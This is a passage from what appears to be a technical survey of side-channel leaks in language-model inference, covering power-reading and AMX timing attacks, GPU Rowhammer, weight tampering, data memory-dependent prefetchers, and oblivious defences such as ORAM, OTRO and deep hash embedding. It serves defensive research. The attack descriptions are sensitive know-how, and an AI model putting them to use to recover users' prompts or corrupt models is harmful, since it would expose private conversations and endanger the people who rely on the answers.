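Customers can try two defences themselves. They can rent a second instance and issue random barriers from it, which uses another share of the GPU, or they can merge many short kernels into a few long ones. Merging kernels can also make the model faster, but it takes a lot of engineering and is difficult for programs that depend on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

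### Leaks through power

Users whose caches are separated still share the GPU's power supply. On some servers, any program can read the whole GPU's power use, which includes every MIG instance. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this reading to infer users' ages on an A100. They studied models that compress part of a conversation into a fixed-size summary, called the recurrent state. This state influences which experts handle later tokens, which changes how much power the GPU draws. The model therefore leaked information about an earlier private conversation while processing only public text.

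The attacker needed repeated requests in the victim's session, measurements of known sessions for comparison, and a service that allowed both. The conversations were synthetic. But the attacker's program had no administrator rights and didn't need to run anything on the GPU. Blocking access to the power readings would stop the attack, and Fu and colleagues note that NVIDIA already recommends turning such readings off for MIG and confidential computing, in response to an earlier attack.

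#### GATEBLEED: a matrix unit that needs time to wake

Some CPUs now contain accelerators. Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors have had a matrix multiplication unit, called AMX, in each core since their fourth generation. To save energy, the processor cuts power to parts of this unit while the unit is idle, a technique known as power gating. The next program to use it has to wait for those parts to power up.

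*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay. A multiplication took about 50 cycles when the unit had just been used and up to 20,000 after a long pause, with three intermediate levels. An attacker who takes turns with the victim on one core can time its own multiplication. If the multiplication finishes quickly, the victim has used the unit recently.

The attacker learns whether the victim did a certain kind of work, but not which data it used. This reveals private information if the program uses that information to decide whether to do the work. Some models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and they tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. By detecting early stops, Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell whether a given example had been in the training data with 81 percent accuracy for a transformer, the type of network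 behind language models, and over 99 percent for an image classifier. In a mixture-of-experts model, they identified the chosen expert every time.

A mixture-of-experts model is vulnerable in this way only if its experts use the matrix unit differently, for instance because they differ in size. A dense model that uses the unit for every token would reveal little about its text. Use of the unit can still reveal the batch size in llama.cpp, because its underlying code library uses the unit only when processing more than one request or token at once.

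Cache partitioning has no effect on this attack, because the multiplication doesn't touch the cache. Turning off SMT doesn't help either, since the attacker can run before and after the victim instead of alongside it. The delay was also visible when the victim ran inside SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs. Dedicated cores should stop an attacker on the same machine, because the attacker couldn't access the victim's matrix unit.

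These defences wouldn't stop someone who only times the model's answers. For the transformer that stops early, response times for training examples and other examples differed by about 500,000 cycles, or 0.17 milliseconds at 3 GHz. That difference is small to measure over a network, but an attacker may be able to repeat the request and average out the noise.

Kalyanapu and colleagues consider the most practical mitigation to be switching the unit off whenever the core changes programs, so that the unit is in the same state for every program. This raised power consumption by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how often the core switched programs. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that mitigates the most serious variants on its servers.

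### Memory faults are a different danger

Unlike the attacks described so far, which only read information, Rowhammer changes it. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. On a GPU, a flipped bit in a model's weights could make its answers worse, and one in a page table could give a program access to another user's memory.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. A typical design repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two, so it stops simple Rowhammer attacks, but several flips at once can get past it. Security Arsenal, a security company, reports on its blog that researchers bypassed NVIDIA's ECC with an attack called GPUThor, crashed GPU drivers and gained full administrator rights on the host. ECC is still worth turning on, but the blog post suggests that providers shouldn't rely on it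 alone to separate tenants. MIG may help because each instance has its own memory channels, so an attacker's rows should not lie next to a victim's.

Research on tampering with a model was also widely reported in October 2026, including by CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the security company Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights, after which the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA responded that strong memory-access protections block this route. That suggests the researchers wrote to memory directly instead of using Rowhammer, but the Taiwanese report doesn't name the mechanism. Either way, the attack corrupts answers and doesn't leak prompts, so the defences against side channels would not prevent it.

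### Does moving everything to the GPU solve the problem?

Moving a whole model to a separate graphics card stops the attacks on embedding tables and skipped neurons described earlier, as long as the attacker can't observe the card's memory accesses. A GPU with a single tenant also avoids attacks that cross time slices and MIG boundaries.

But "all inference" rarely includes the tokenizer and detokenizer, so TDXRay and the attack by Weiss and colleagues would still work.

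Moving a model from the CPU to a shared GPU may add a new leak without removing the old one. The tokenizer still runs on the CPU, where it exposes the prompt to anyone who can monitor the CPU, and another user of the GPU may now learn the model and the length of the reply. Running the tokenizer on the GPU too would remove the CPU leak but would be considerably slower. It also would not stop other customers of the same service from timing its replies.

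A GPU reserved for one customer is therefore suitable for running a dense model's arithmetic, provided that something else protects the text on its way in and out. A mixture-of-experts model needs more protection even on a reserved GPU, because a hostile host or another user of the same service may still be able to measure how the model's computation varies with the text.

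## Can memory accesses be made independent of the text?

Programmers can make memory accesses independent of the text in the tokenizer, the embedding table and the detokenizer, which expose text most directly. The overhead is modest for most models. Nobody has yet shown a low-overhead way to do this for models that skip neurons or choose among experts.

### What makes a program oblivious

Take two messages of equal length, "I have diabetes" and "I have insomnia". A program is oblivious if someone who records every memory address it accesses can't tell which of the two it processed. Formally, let *T(x)* be the trace of addresses for an input *x*. For any two inputs *x* and *y* of the same length, and any observer *A* with realistic computing power, an oblivious program must satisfy

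|Pr[*A(T(x))* = 1] − Pr[*A(T(y))* = 1]| ≈ 0.

Here the observer *A* examines a trace and answers 1 or 0, and the difference measures how well its answers separate the two inputs. A program may access memory at random and produce different traces, as long as the observer can't tell which input a trace came from. The definition allows the length of the input to leak.

According to *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026), branches and loop lengths must not depend on secret data either. Instead of branching, an oblivious program can use a conditional move, an instruction that picks one of two values inside the processor's registers without accessing memory.

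Cryptographers first designed oblivious methods for a trusted client that stores data on an untrusted server, where the attacker sees only the server's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the host can also observe accesses to the memory that serves as the client's. The program's own bookkeeping must therefore be oblivious too, a requirement known as double obliviousness.

### Reading the whole table

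The simplest oblivious lookup reads every row of a table and keeps the one it needs. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 128,256 embedding rows, each with 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes, so one lookup reads

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 1.05 GB.

A CPU that reads memory at 50 GB per second needs 21 milliseconds to read the full embedding table, whereas an ordinary lookup reads only 8 KB. But generating one token already requires reading nearly the whole model, about 16 GB, which takes about 320 milliseconds at the same speed. Reading the full table would therefore increase the time per token by only about 7 percent.

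Prompts are harder because prefill looks up many tokens at once. With a separate pass over the table for each token, a 1,000-token prompt would require 1.05 TB of reads and take 21 seconds. Picking out all 1,000 rows in a single pass brings the reading time back to 21 milliseconds. The program still has to check every row against every token, so batching reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. If the program does the selection as a matrix multiplication, it needs about 525 million multiplications per token, which is again about 7 percent of the roughly 8 billion needed for the model itself.

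These figures assume that the program uses all the available memory bandwidth. In *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) measured a full scan for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Its table is only a fifth the size of Llama 3's, but scanning it added about 20 milliseconds per generated token. With 12 requests at once, the scans added only 22 milliseconds, probably because different threads worked on different requests. Their program scanned the table separately for each prompt token, so sharing one scan among these tokens might have made prefill faster.

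### Computing the vector instead of looking it up

Umar and colleagues recommend replacing the embedding table with a small neural network, an approach called deep hash embedding. Other researchers had developed it to save memory in recommendation systems. It works in three steps:

1. The program feeds the token's number *x* into *k* different hash functions. Each computes ((*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *p*) mod *m*, with its own fixed values for *a*, *b* and *p*.
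2. It scales the *k* results to numbers between −1 and 1.
3. It passes these numbers through ordinary neural-network layers, which output the token's vector.

A toy hash function with *a* = 31, *b* = 7, *p* = 1,000,003 and *m* = 1,000 maps "Hello" (token 9,259) to 36, which scales to about −0.93. It maps " World" (token 4,109) to 386, which scales to about −0.23. A single hash function gives some tokens the same value, but the version for GPT-2 medium uses 2,048 hash functions.

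The program performs the same multiplications on the same weights for every token, so only the values in the calculation change. The network for GPT-2 medium has about 15 million weights, while the embedding table has 51 million numbers, so using the network also takes less work than scanning the whole table.

Umar and colleagues compared five methods inside Intel SGX on a server processor, using a 256-token prompt. The table gives times in milliseconds and includes two forms of oblivious RAM, which the next part explains.

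| Method | Prefill, 1 request | Each new token, 1 request | Prefill, 12 requests | Each new token, 12 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup (not protected) | 184 | 37.2 | 3,114 | 117.6 |
| Full scan | 535 | 57.1 | 7,982 | 139.6 |
| Path ORAM | 3,356 | 51.5 | 41,205 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 | 38.6 | 3,980 | 126.9 |
| Deep hash embedding | 190 | 38.9 | 3,243 | 118.9 |

Deep hash embedding was the fastest protected method in every case except decoding for a single request, where Circuit ORAM was slightly faster. Its total overhead was 2 to 5 percent.

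The change slightly worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 14.6 to 15.0. This result required fine-tuning the whole model, because training only the new embedding layers didn't work well enough. A customer who downloads an open model would therefore have to fine-tune it before using the method. Umar and colleagues didn't test a larger language model, so the loss of quality in current models is unknown. A full scan returns exactly the same vectors as the original table and needs no training, which may make it the better choice for a large model on a CPU.

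Token selection needs attention as well as the embedding table. At the end of each decode step, the program searches a list of scores for the most probable token. An ordinary search may branch each time it finds a higher score, so Umar and colleagues rewrote it with conditional moves, which added less than 0.4 percent to generation time. They considered only models that always pick the top token. Many services instead choose at random among several likely tokens, which can involve sorting and would need its own oblivious version.

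They also assumed that a trusted device belonging to the user does the tokenizing and detokenizing. Tokenizers are usually public, even for proprietary models, so this could be a low-overhead defence on its own. The service would never handle the text, but it would have to accept encrypted token numbers instead, and any filter or tool on the server that needs readable text would bring the leak back.

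### Hiding a lookup by moving the data

Instead of reading the whole table, oblivious RAM (ORAM) moves entries around so that an address doesn't reveal which entry the program requested. The most common designs store the data in a tree. Each node holds a few blocks, often four, some of them dummies. A position map records which leaf each block is assigned to, and the block can be anywhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A small store called the stash holds blocks that don't currently fit in the tree.

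In Path ORAM, the simplest version, a lookup works as follows:

1. The program finds the block's leaf in the position map.
2. It reads every block on the path to that leaf into the stash.
3. It takes the block it wanted and assigns it a new random leaf.
4. It writes the path back, placing each block as deep in the tree as that block's own leaf allows.

An observer sees the program read a random path each time. If the prompt contains "the" twice, the second lookup follows a path chosen independently of the first. With 128,256 entries, the tree has 17 levels below the root, so a path contains 18 nodes and 72 blocks. Reading 72 blocks is far less work than reading 128,256, but much more than reading one.

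Looking up an entry in the position map would reveal which block the program wanted, so the program stores the map in a second, smaller ORAM. The second ORAM's own map goes into a third, and so on until the last map is small enough to scan in full.

Software also has to search the stash obliviously. Path ORAM repeats this search for every node it writes back. Circuit ORAM reads two extra paths per lookup, but it scans its much smaller stash only once. In Umar and colleagues' setup, Circuit ORAM's stash held 10 blocks and Path ORAM's held 150, which helps explain why Circuit ORAM was 13 times faster in prefill for one request.

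### Square-root ORAM

An older design, square-root ORAM, keeps *N* entries and √*N* dummies in one array, shuffled by a secret permutation. Its stash holds up to √*N* entries.

1. The program scans the whole stash for the entry.
2. If the entry isn't there, the program fetches it from the array.
3. If it is there, the program fetches the next unused dummy from the array instead.
4. After √*N* lookups, the program reshuffles everything and starts again with an empty stash.

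The dummies hide repetition. If a prompt contains "the" twice, its entry is already in the stash at the second lookup. If the program then fetched nothing, or fetched the same slot again, an observer would learn that a word had come up twice. Because the program fetches a dummy instead, the observer sees one new slot per lookup, each apparently chosen at random.

The drawback is the reshuffling, called a rebuild. For a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the standard stash holds about 358, so the program must rebuild the array about every 358 lookups. The sort used in each rebuild must also be oblivious, and the number of operations it needs grows in proportion to *N* log² *N*.

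A tokenizer reaches that limit quickly. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1, because the tokenizer also searches the merge table for neighbouring pieces it can join. The vocabulary and about 280,000 merge rules bring the table to about 408,000 entries and the standard stash to 639. The program would have to rebuild roughly every 41 tokens.

### How slow is an oblivious tokenizer?

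TDXRay, which showed that prompts can be read from a tokenizer's memory accesses, also tried an existing oblivious map as a defence. Lee and colleagues later tested several other designs in HuggingFace's tokenizer library.

| Design | Slowdown | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious map in the TDXRay test | 53–369× | Vocabulary lookups |
| Tuned tree ORAM | 19.3× | Whole tokenizer |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1× | Whole tokenizer |
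| Square-root ORAM, ignoring rebuilds | 3.6× | Whole tokenizer |
| Tokenizer on the GPU | 631.7× | Whole tokenizer |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. TDXRay timed individual lookups against a standard hash map, and the slowdown depended on the space reserved for each string. Even the slow lookups took only microseconds, so for short prompts the model's computation still took most of the total time.

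Lee and colleagues found that tokenization normally takes 3 to 10 percent of the time to first token (TTFT). If it takes 10 percent, a tokenizer that takes 19.3 times as long nearly triples the TTFT, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 19.3 ≈ 2.8. In their tests, tree ORAM multiplied the TTFT by 3.1 on average and by 5.1 in the worst case.

The GPU did so badly because each merge in tokenization depends on the result of the previous one, and different words need different numbers of merges. GPUs are fast when thousands of threads execute the same instruction together, but here the threads soon need to execute different instructions.

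Rebuilds cause almost all the slowdown of square-root ORAM. Without them, the ORAM would add only 18 percent to the time to first token. Lee and colleagues therefore designed OTRO to rebuild while the user is waiting for something else.

### OTRO: rebuilding in the background

Because a tokenizer's tables never change while the program runs, OTRO can keep many copies of them, each shuffled with its own secret permutation, without synchronizing them. It uses one copy for lookups until that copy's stash is full, then switches to the next and rebuilds the first in the background. The choice of copy depends only on how many lookups the program has made, so the switch reveals nothing about the text.

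To look up an entry, OTRO first hashes a string, or a pair of token numbers, to get the number of a 16-entry bucket. It then applies the current copy's permutation to locate that bucket, and reads the whole bucket to find the right entry. OTRO computes the hash and the permutation in the processor's registers, so there is no position map to protect. The vocabulary and merge rules share one table, so an observer cannot tell the two kinds of lookup apart.

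Lee and colleagues also enlarged the stash. The standard size of √*N* balances the time spent scanning the stash against the time spent rebuilding, but any size is secure. They chose 16,000 places for Llama 3.1, which reduces rebuilds to about one per 1,000 tokens. Each scan then takes about 2 microseconds, roughly 20 times as long as with the standard size.

Long prompts could still use up the copies faster than the server rebuilds them. OTRO therefore cuts each prompt into chunks. While the GPU runs prefill on one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and rebuilds used copies. This works if the server can rebuild copies at least as fast as the GPU's demand for tokens uses them up:

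copies used per second = (lookups per token × tokens per second) / stash size.

With Llama 3.1, the GPU processed about 25,000 tokens per second, so the formula gives 15.5 × 25,000 / 16,000 ≈ 24 copies per second. The server could rebuild 28 copies per second, so a pool of 29 was enough. Without rebuilding, finishing a 100,000-word prompt would take 111 copies.

The formula also shows when the method fails. Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model runs prefill fast enough to use up 48 copies per second, but the server could rebuild only about 14 of Gemma's larger table. On long prompts, its TTFT stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times as high as with an ordinary tokenizer.

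The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also falls slightly short by the same formula, at nearly 17 copies per second, but Lee and colleagues count it as feasible. It still performed well, probably because prefill slows as prompts get longer. A 100,000-word prompt used about 115 copies over 11 seconds, or 10 per second, which the server could sustain.

#### What the tests found

Lee and colleagues ran OTRO in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For 2,000-word prompts, OTRO roughly doubled the time to first token (TTFT) of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and the larger Gemma model, though only to about a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words, the TTFT was 2.4 to 4.1 percent lower than with the ordinary tokenizer.

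OTRO was faster because it overlapped tokenization with prefill, not because it was oblivious. The ordinary tokenizer in this comparison finished the whole prompt before prefill began. An unprotected tokenizer that also worked in chunks would probably have been a few percent faster than OTRO. Lee and colleagues also turned off a cache of recently tokenized words in every version, because its hits and misses would leak information. Ordinary tokenizers keep that cache, so they may be faster than the one in the test. But tokenization takes so little of the TTFT for long prompts that neither point changes the result much.

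A second test measured Llama 3.1 while it served many users, with prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 words. At full load, OTRO handled more than 98 percent as many requests per second as the ordinary system. The slowest 1 percent of requests waited 3 to 4 percent longer at full load and 13 to 28 percent longer at the lightest load tested. With 4,000-word prompts, the largest relative increase was from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds. The tree-based design from the TDXRay test handled about 0.85 requests per second at that length, compared with 4.4 for OTRO. Every lookup in a tree ORAM changes the tree, so requests had to wait for one another.

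OTRO gains its speed by using more memory. The pool of copies takes 1.2 to 2.4 GB, depending on the model, and rebuilding temporarily needs about as much again. Tree ORAM with the same addressing method needs only 56 to 112 MB. A few gigabytes hardly matter on the test machine, which had 300 GB, but would matter on a laptop. OTRO also needs spare processor cores, because the calculation of the pool's size assumes at least as many rebuilding threads as copies. The test machine had 64 virtual processors.

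#### Protecting the reply

The detokenizer is easier to protect because it looks up only one token every few tens of milliseconds. OTRO uses Tree ORAM for this, which is fast enough and takes only 50 to 68 MB. The time between tokens stayed within 1 percent of normal. OTRO gives every string as much space as the longest one in the vocabulary, so an entry's size doesn't reveal the string's length.

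This should block the attack by Weiss and colleagues. Their attacker could still see when the detokenizer ran and count the tokens, but the count alone is almost useless for reconstructing a reply.

#### What an observer can still learn

OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads, but not the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested how much this reveals with 20,000 real prompts, assuming the attacker has the full list and wants to know which one the user sent. The length in bytes alone narrowed the list to about 47 prompts on average. The number of lookups narrowed it further, to about 3, because texts of equal length can need different numbers of merges.

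OTRO can hide this second signal by adding dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600. This leaves the attacker with about 46 candidates, almost as many as if they knew only the length. The dummy lookups take up to 92 milliseconds, but the GPU is usually busy with prefill during that time.

For prompts longer than 500 bytes, the length alone narrowed the candidates to about two. However, a real attacker rarely has a list that contains the user's exact prompt. Without one, the length shows how much the user wrote but little about the subject. Services can also hide the length by padding requests to a few standard sizes.

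OTRO makes the table lookups oblivious but not the loop that merges the pieces of each word, and this leak may be more serious than Lee and colleagues suggest. They write that the loop reveals at most each word's length and number of tokens, and that an attacker already knows these from the length of the input. But the total length of a prompt doesn't reveal the length of each word. Word lengths of 1, 4 and 8 fit "I have diabetes" and "I have insomnia" but rule out "I have asthma", and in a long sentence they could exclude most alternatives. Lee and colleagues don't include this information in their count of remaining candidates. They leave to future work a fully oblivious merge loop, which would use a fixed-size buffer for every word.

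The protection also covers only the tokenizer and detokenizer. If the embedding table is on the CPU, it needs a full scan, deep hash embedding or an ORAM of its own.

### Skipped neurons

Model-serving programs that skip inactive neurons are much harder to make oblivious, because skipping saves time by making memory accesses depend on the text. A rough calculation suggests that ORAM would cancel this saving, though Jo and colleagues don't estimate its overhead for such programs.

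OPT-6.7b is the sparsest model tested. Each of its layers has 16,384 neurons, and about 240 of them (1.5 percent) are active for a typical token. In a tree ORAM with four blocks per node, fetching one neuron's weights means reading 15 nodes, or 60 blocks. Fetching 240 neurons would take about 14,400 block reads, nearly as many as the 16,384 needed to read every neuron without ORAM. The program would also have to write all those blocks back. In a model where half the neurons are active, fetching them through ORAM would take 30 times as many reads as reading every neuron without it.

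OTRO's method doesn't carry over easily to the model's weights either. They are read-only, like the tokenizer's tables, but much larger. The weights that OPT-6.7b can skip take up about 4.3 GB, so 29 shuffled copies would need about 125 GB, and the server would have to keep reshuffling them.

A method designed for a particular task can do much better than general-purpose ORAM. Qu and colleagues built TENNOR to train networks with very wide layers inside a TDX virtual machine. It uses a form of hashing that puts similar items in the same bucket, so the program can find the neurons likely to respond to an input without checking all of them. TENNOR goes through the neurons in a fixed order and obliviously fetches the training examples that match each one, whereas the usual approach takes each example and looks for matching neurons.

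TENNOR trained 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on Path ORAM, and cut one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. But it was designed for training classifiers with up to hundreds of thousands of output labels, not for running language models. A speedup over Path ORAM also doesn't show that the method would be faster than running a language model with all its neurons. For now, the only well-understood fix is to turn the shortcut off and use every neuron.

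### Choosing experts

Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem, and their choice of experts reveals more about the text than earlier attacks suggested. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. They trained a network to recover text from the chosen experts alone, and it correctly identified 91.2 percent of tokens in 32-token passages of web text. A simpler network that processed one token at a time identified 63.1 percent, so context made a large difference here too.

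There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the choice in a single layer can provide up to 15 bits of information about a token. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes 17.6 bits. Some of the information is repeated across layers, but 24 layers together still provide plenty.

Nuriyev and Kulp gave their network perfect records of the experts used in every layer, so their result shows what such records contain but not what an attacker could measure. However, Ding and colleagues used side channels on a different model to get nearly perfect records when the machine was otherwise idle, so hiding only part of the signal would be risky.

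An oblivious program could run every expert for every token and discard the results it doesn't need. This would multiply the experts' computation by 8 in gpt-oss-20b, and by nearly 11 in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses 6 of its 64 experts for each token.

*SecMoE* (2026) describes a more efficient approach for secure two-party computation, a cryptographic method in which two parties compute a result without showing each other their data. It secretly selects the parameters of the chosen experts, then computes with only those. Lee and colleagues consider such cryptographic methods too slow for interactive use. Selecting parameters first could also save arithmetic inside a TEE, but the program would still have to read every expert's weights to hide which ones it selected. During decode for a single user, reading weights usually takes most of the time, so the saving would be small.

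Prefill offers more room for a compromise. When gpt-oss-20b processes a 1,000-token prompt, each expert in a layer receives 125 tokens on average. A program could give every expert 250 places and fill the unused ones with dummies, which would double the experts' work instead of multiplying it by 8. But if the router sent more than 250 tokens to one expert, the program would have to drop some of them, which could make the answer worse, or add places and reveal that the expert received many tokens. Nuriyev and Kulp list this kind of padding among possible defences but didn't measure its overhead.

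## What must hardware guarantee for software defences to hold?

An oblivious program protects a prompt only if the processor adds no memory accesses or delays that depend on the text. Ordinary processors can add both, because they run instructions speculatively and take shortcuts that depend on the data. Intel and Arm now guarantee that certain instructions take the same time for any data, and researchers have built processors with stronger guarantees. The commercial guarantees suit the small table lookups in a tokenizer much better than the arithmetic of a language model.

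### How correct code can still leak

When a program reaches a branch, the processor often can't yet determine which path the program will take. It predicts the path and starts executing it, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded stays in the cache. Spectre attacks cause wrong predictions and then infer secrets from what remains in the cache.

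Prefetchers load data before the program requests it. Most of them predict from the addresses the program has already accessed, which reveal nothing secret if the program is oblivious. A data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) also examines the data itself. If a value looks like an address, the DMP loads the data stored there. A secret value can then determine which memory line the processor loads, even though no instruction in the program uses that value as an address.

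Some instructions also take longer for certain values. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a simple processor that needs 32 cycles for most divisions but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1.

No published attack appears to have recovered a language model's text through speculation, a data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) or value-dependent instruction timing. Attackers haven't needed these three leaks, because ordinary table lookups are easier to exploit. The three leaks matter mainly to programmers who have already removed such lookups.

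### Hardware-software contracts

Neither hardware nor software can prevent leaks alone. One of Reineke's example programs waits 1 second if a secret bit is set and 100 seconds if it isn't, so it leaks the bit on any processor. Other programs are safe on one processor but leak on another, and programmers can't tell which processors are safe because vendors don't publish enough detail about their chips.

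Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a way to divide the responsibility. A hardware-software contract specifies what an attacker may learn from a program's execution. It refers only to the program's instructions, so programmers can use it without knowing how the caches or predictors work. It has two parts:

- The observation model defines what each step reveals. A common choice is the address of every instruction, load and store, but not the values loaded.
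- The execution model defines which steps count. A sequential contract includes only the steps that the program really takes. A speculative contract also follows the wrong side of each branch for a limited number of steps.

Let *C(p, s)* be the list of observations when program *p* starts with memory contents *s*, and let *H(p, s)* be what an attacker can measure on the real processor, such as the state of its caches. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program *p* and every pair of starting contents *s* and *t*,

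if *C(p, s)* = *C(p, t)*, then *H(p, s)* = *H(p, t)*.

A program is secure under the contract if *C(p, s)* = *C(p, t)* whenever *s* and *t* differ only in secret data, such as a prompt that contains "I have diabetes" in one and "I have insomnia" in the other. If the program is secure under the contract and the chip satisfies the contract, the attacker's measurements are the same for both prompts. Programmers can check the program without access to the chip's design, and chip designers can check the chip without seeing the program.

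The more observations a contract includes, the easier it is for hardware to satisfy and the harder it is for programmers to write secure code. A processor that satisfied a contract with no observations could run any program safely.

#### One program under two contracts

This four-line program uses a fast lookup, but only for text that is public:

```
1  x = text[i]
2  if text_is_public:
3      y = x * 64
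4      z = table[y]
```

Suppose the text is secret, so the program should skip lines 3 and 4. The table compares the observations when `text[i]` is 3 and when it is 5, assuming each table entry is one byte.

| Contract | Observations if the value is 3 | Observations if the value is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Load `text[i]`, skip to the end | Load `text[i]`, skip to the end |
| Speculative | The same, plus a load 192 bytes into the table | The same, plus a load 320 bytes into the table |

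The program is secure under the sequential contract but not under the speculative one. If the processor wrongly predicts that the text is public, it runs lines 3 and 4 and loads a different cache line for each value. Guarnieri and colleagues tested a program with the same structure and got the same results. Their program was secure under both contracts once it had a speculation barrier after the branch, which makes the processor wait until it knows the branch's outcome.

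Many proposed hardware defences against Spectre wouldn't protect this program. Some delay only loads whose address depends on speculatively loaded data. Here the program loads the secret in line 1, before the branch, so these defences wouldn't delay the load in line 4. Guarnieri and colleagues found that the defences they studied stop a program from reading data outside its permitted area, but don't protect secrets that the program has loaded legitimately. A tokenizer has to load the prompt, so the prompt may be at risk even on a chip whose vendor says it resists Spectre.

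#### What researchers have checked

Researchers have proved that some small processors with public designs satisfy a contract. These processors implement RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use. Reineke lists three simple cores verified with the LeaVe tool, and notes that another method handled a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. The chips in laptops and servers are far more complex, and their designs are secret.

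For those chips, researchers rely on testing. The tool Revizor generates programs and pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under a contract, then runs them to check whether the processor leaks the difference. Such testing has found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but it can't show that none remain.

There are also tools for checking software, but many don't scale to large programs. Guarnieri and colleagues used theirs on eight short programs. An oblivious table lookup is probably small enough to check, but a complete inference program is probably too large. Nobody appears to have published a check of either against a speculative contract.

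### What Intel and Arm guarantee

Cryptographers used to measure which instructions take constant time, and the results could change with a new chip. Intel's data-operand-independent timing (DOIT) and Arm's data-independent timing (DIT) replace measurement with a list of instructions whose timing won't depend on their data while a special mode is on. RISC-V has similar lists, Zkt and Zvkt, that always apply.

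Arm lets any program turn on DIT for itself, but on Intel processors only the operating system's kernel can turn on DOIT. Sharma, Grossman and Kohlbrenner (2026) write in *SplittingSecrets* that they know of no operating system that lets an ordinary program request it. Linux developers considered keeping DOIT on permanently, but after Intel's engineers discussed the mode's intended use, LinuxSecurity reported that the developers would have to rework their patches (*Intel's "DOITM" Security Feature Not Intended For Always-On Use*). The performance loss was minimal at the time, but Intel expects it to grow on future chips, according to *Let's DOIT*, a set of slides on compiling cryptographic code.

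The guarantees are also narrower than their names suggest. Reineke points out that they don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and that nobody has yet worked out how to express them precisely as contracts. According to *Let's DOIT*, DOIT doesn't cover division, rotation or floating-point arithmetic.

These gaps affect the oblivious embedding methods differently. A full scan can pick out its row with bitwise operations such as XOR, which is on Intel's list according to a reply on the Linux kernel mailing list. A scan done as a matrix multiplication normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which Intel doesn't cover.

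Deep hash embedding might leak the secret token in a less obvious way, through the time a division instruction takes. Its hash functions divide a number derived from the token by *p* and keep the remainder. If *p* is fixed in the code, a compiler usually replaces the division with multiplications. But each hash function has its own constants, so a programmer might well store them in a table and loop through it, and the compiler would then normally use a division instruction. A programmer who knows this can avoid it, for instance by computing the remainder with multiplications and shifts.

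### GoFetch: when data looks like an address

In constant-time code, secrets must not affect which branch the program takes, which addresses it reads, or the operands of variable-time instructions. *GoFetch* (2024) showed that code can follow all three rules and still leak its keys on Apple's M1.

The M1's DMP checks data as it arrives from memory. The attackers gave inputs to a cryptographic program so that an intermediate result would look like an address only if they had guessed part of the key correctly. They then used the cache to tell whether the DMP had tried to load from that address. They recovered keys this way from widely used implementations of Diffie-Hellman and RSA, and from two newer schemes, Kyber and Dilithium, designed to resist quantum computers.

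#### Would this work on a prompt?

Nobody appears to have tried, but Apple's rule for recognizing addresses gives some idea. According to *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026), a 64-bit value is treated as an address if its bits 32 to 55 match the same bits of the address where it is stored.

Eight characters of plain English fill one 64-bit value, so bits 48 to 55 hold the code for a letter, space or punctuation mark. That code is never zero, but those bits are all zero in an ordinary program's addresses. A continuous run of English text therefore shouldn't pass for an address.

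Token numbers could pass in rare cases. Two 32-bit token numbers make one 64-bit value, which passes only if the second number equals the upper half of the address where the pair is stored. For a list stored between 24 and 28 GB into the program's address range, the second token would have to be number 6. The resulting address would also have to exist for the processor to load anything from it.

Oblivious code that handles real addresses is at greater risk. Suppose a detokenizer scans its whole table and keeps a pointer to the right string so it can copy the string safely later. If it saves the pointer in memory and reads it back, the DMP may follow the pointer and expose the string's location. Lee and colleagues' detokenizer avoids this by storing the strings directly in the table.

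#### What later chips changed

Apple kept the prefetcher in the M2 and M3. A program can disable it by turning on DIT on the M3, but not on the M1 or M2. In April 2024, the developer Hector Martin found an undocumented setting that disables it on those two chips. Only the kernel can change that setting. macOS didn't support the setting at the time, but Asahi Linux, a version of Linux for Macs, does. *GoFetch* reports no tests on chips newer than the M3.

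Intel's 13th-generation desktop chips also have a DMP, which DOIT turns off. This DMP activates less readily than Apple's, so the original attack doesn't work on it. Researchers later found a way to make it leak even when the supposed address is invalid. However, an attacker can't train it from a separate process, so it mostly endangers programs that run untrusted code inside themselves, as browsers do.

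Newer chips make data memory-dependent prefetchers (DMPs) easier to turn off, but vendors haven't abandoned them. Several Arm processors now have DMPs as well.

#### Turning the prefetcher off for a moment isn't enough

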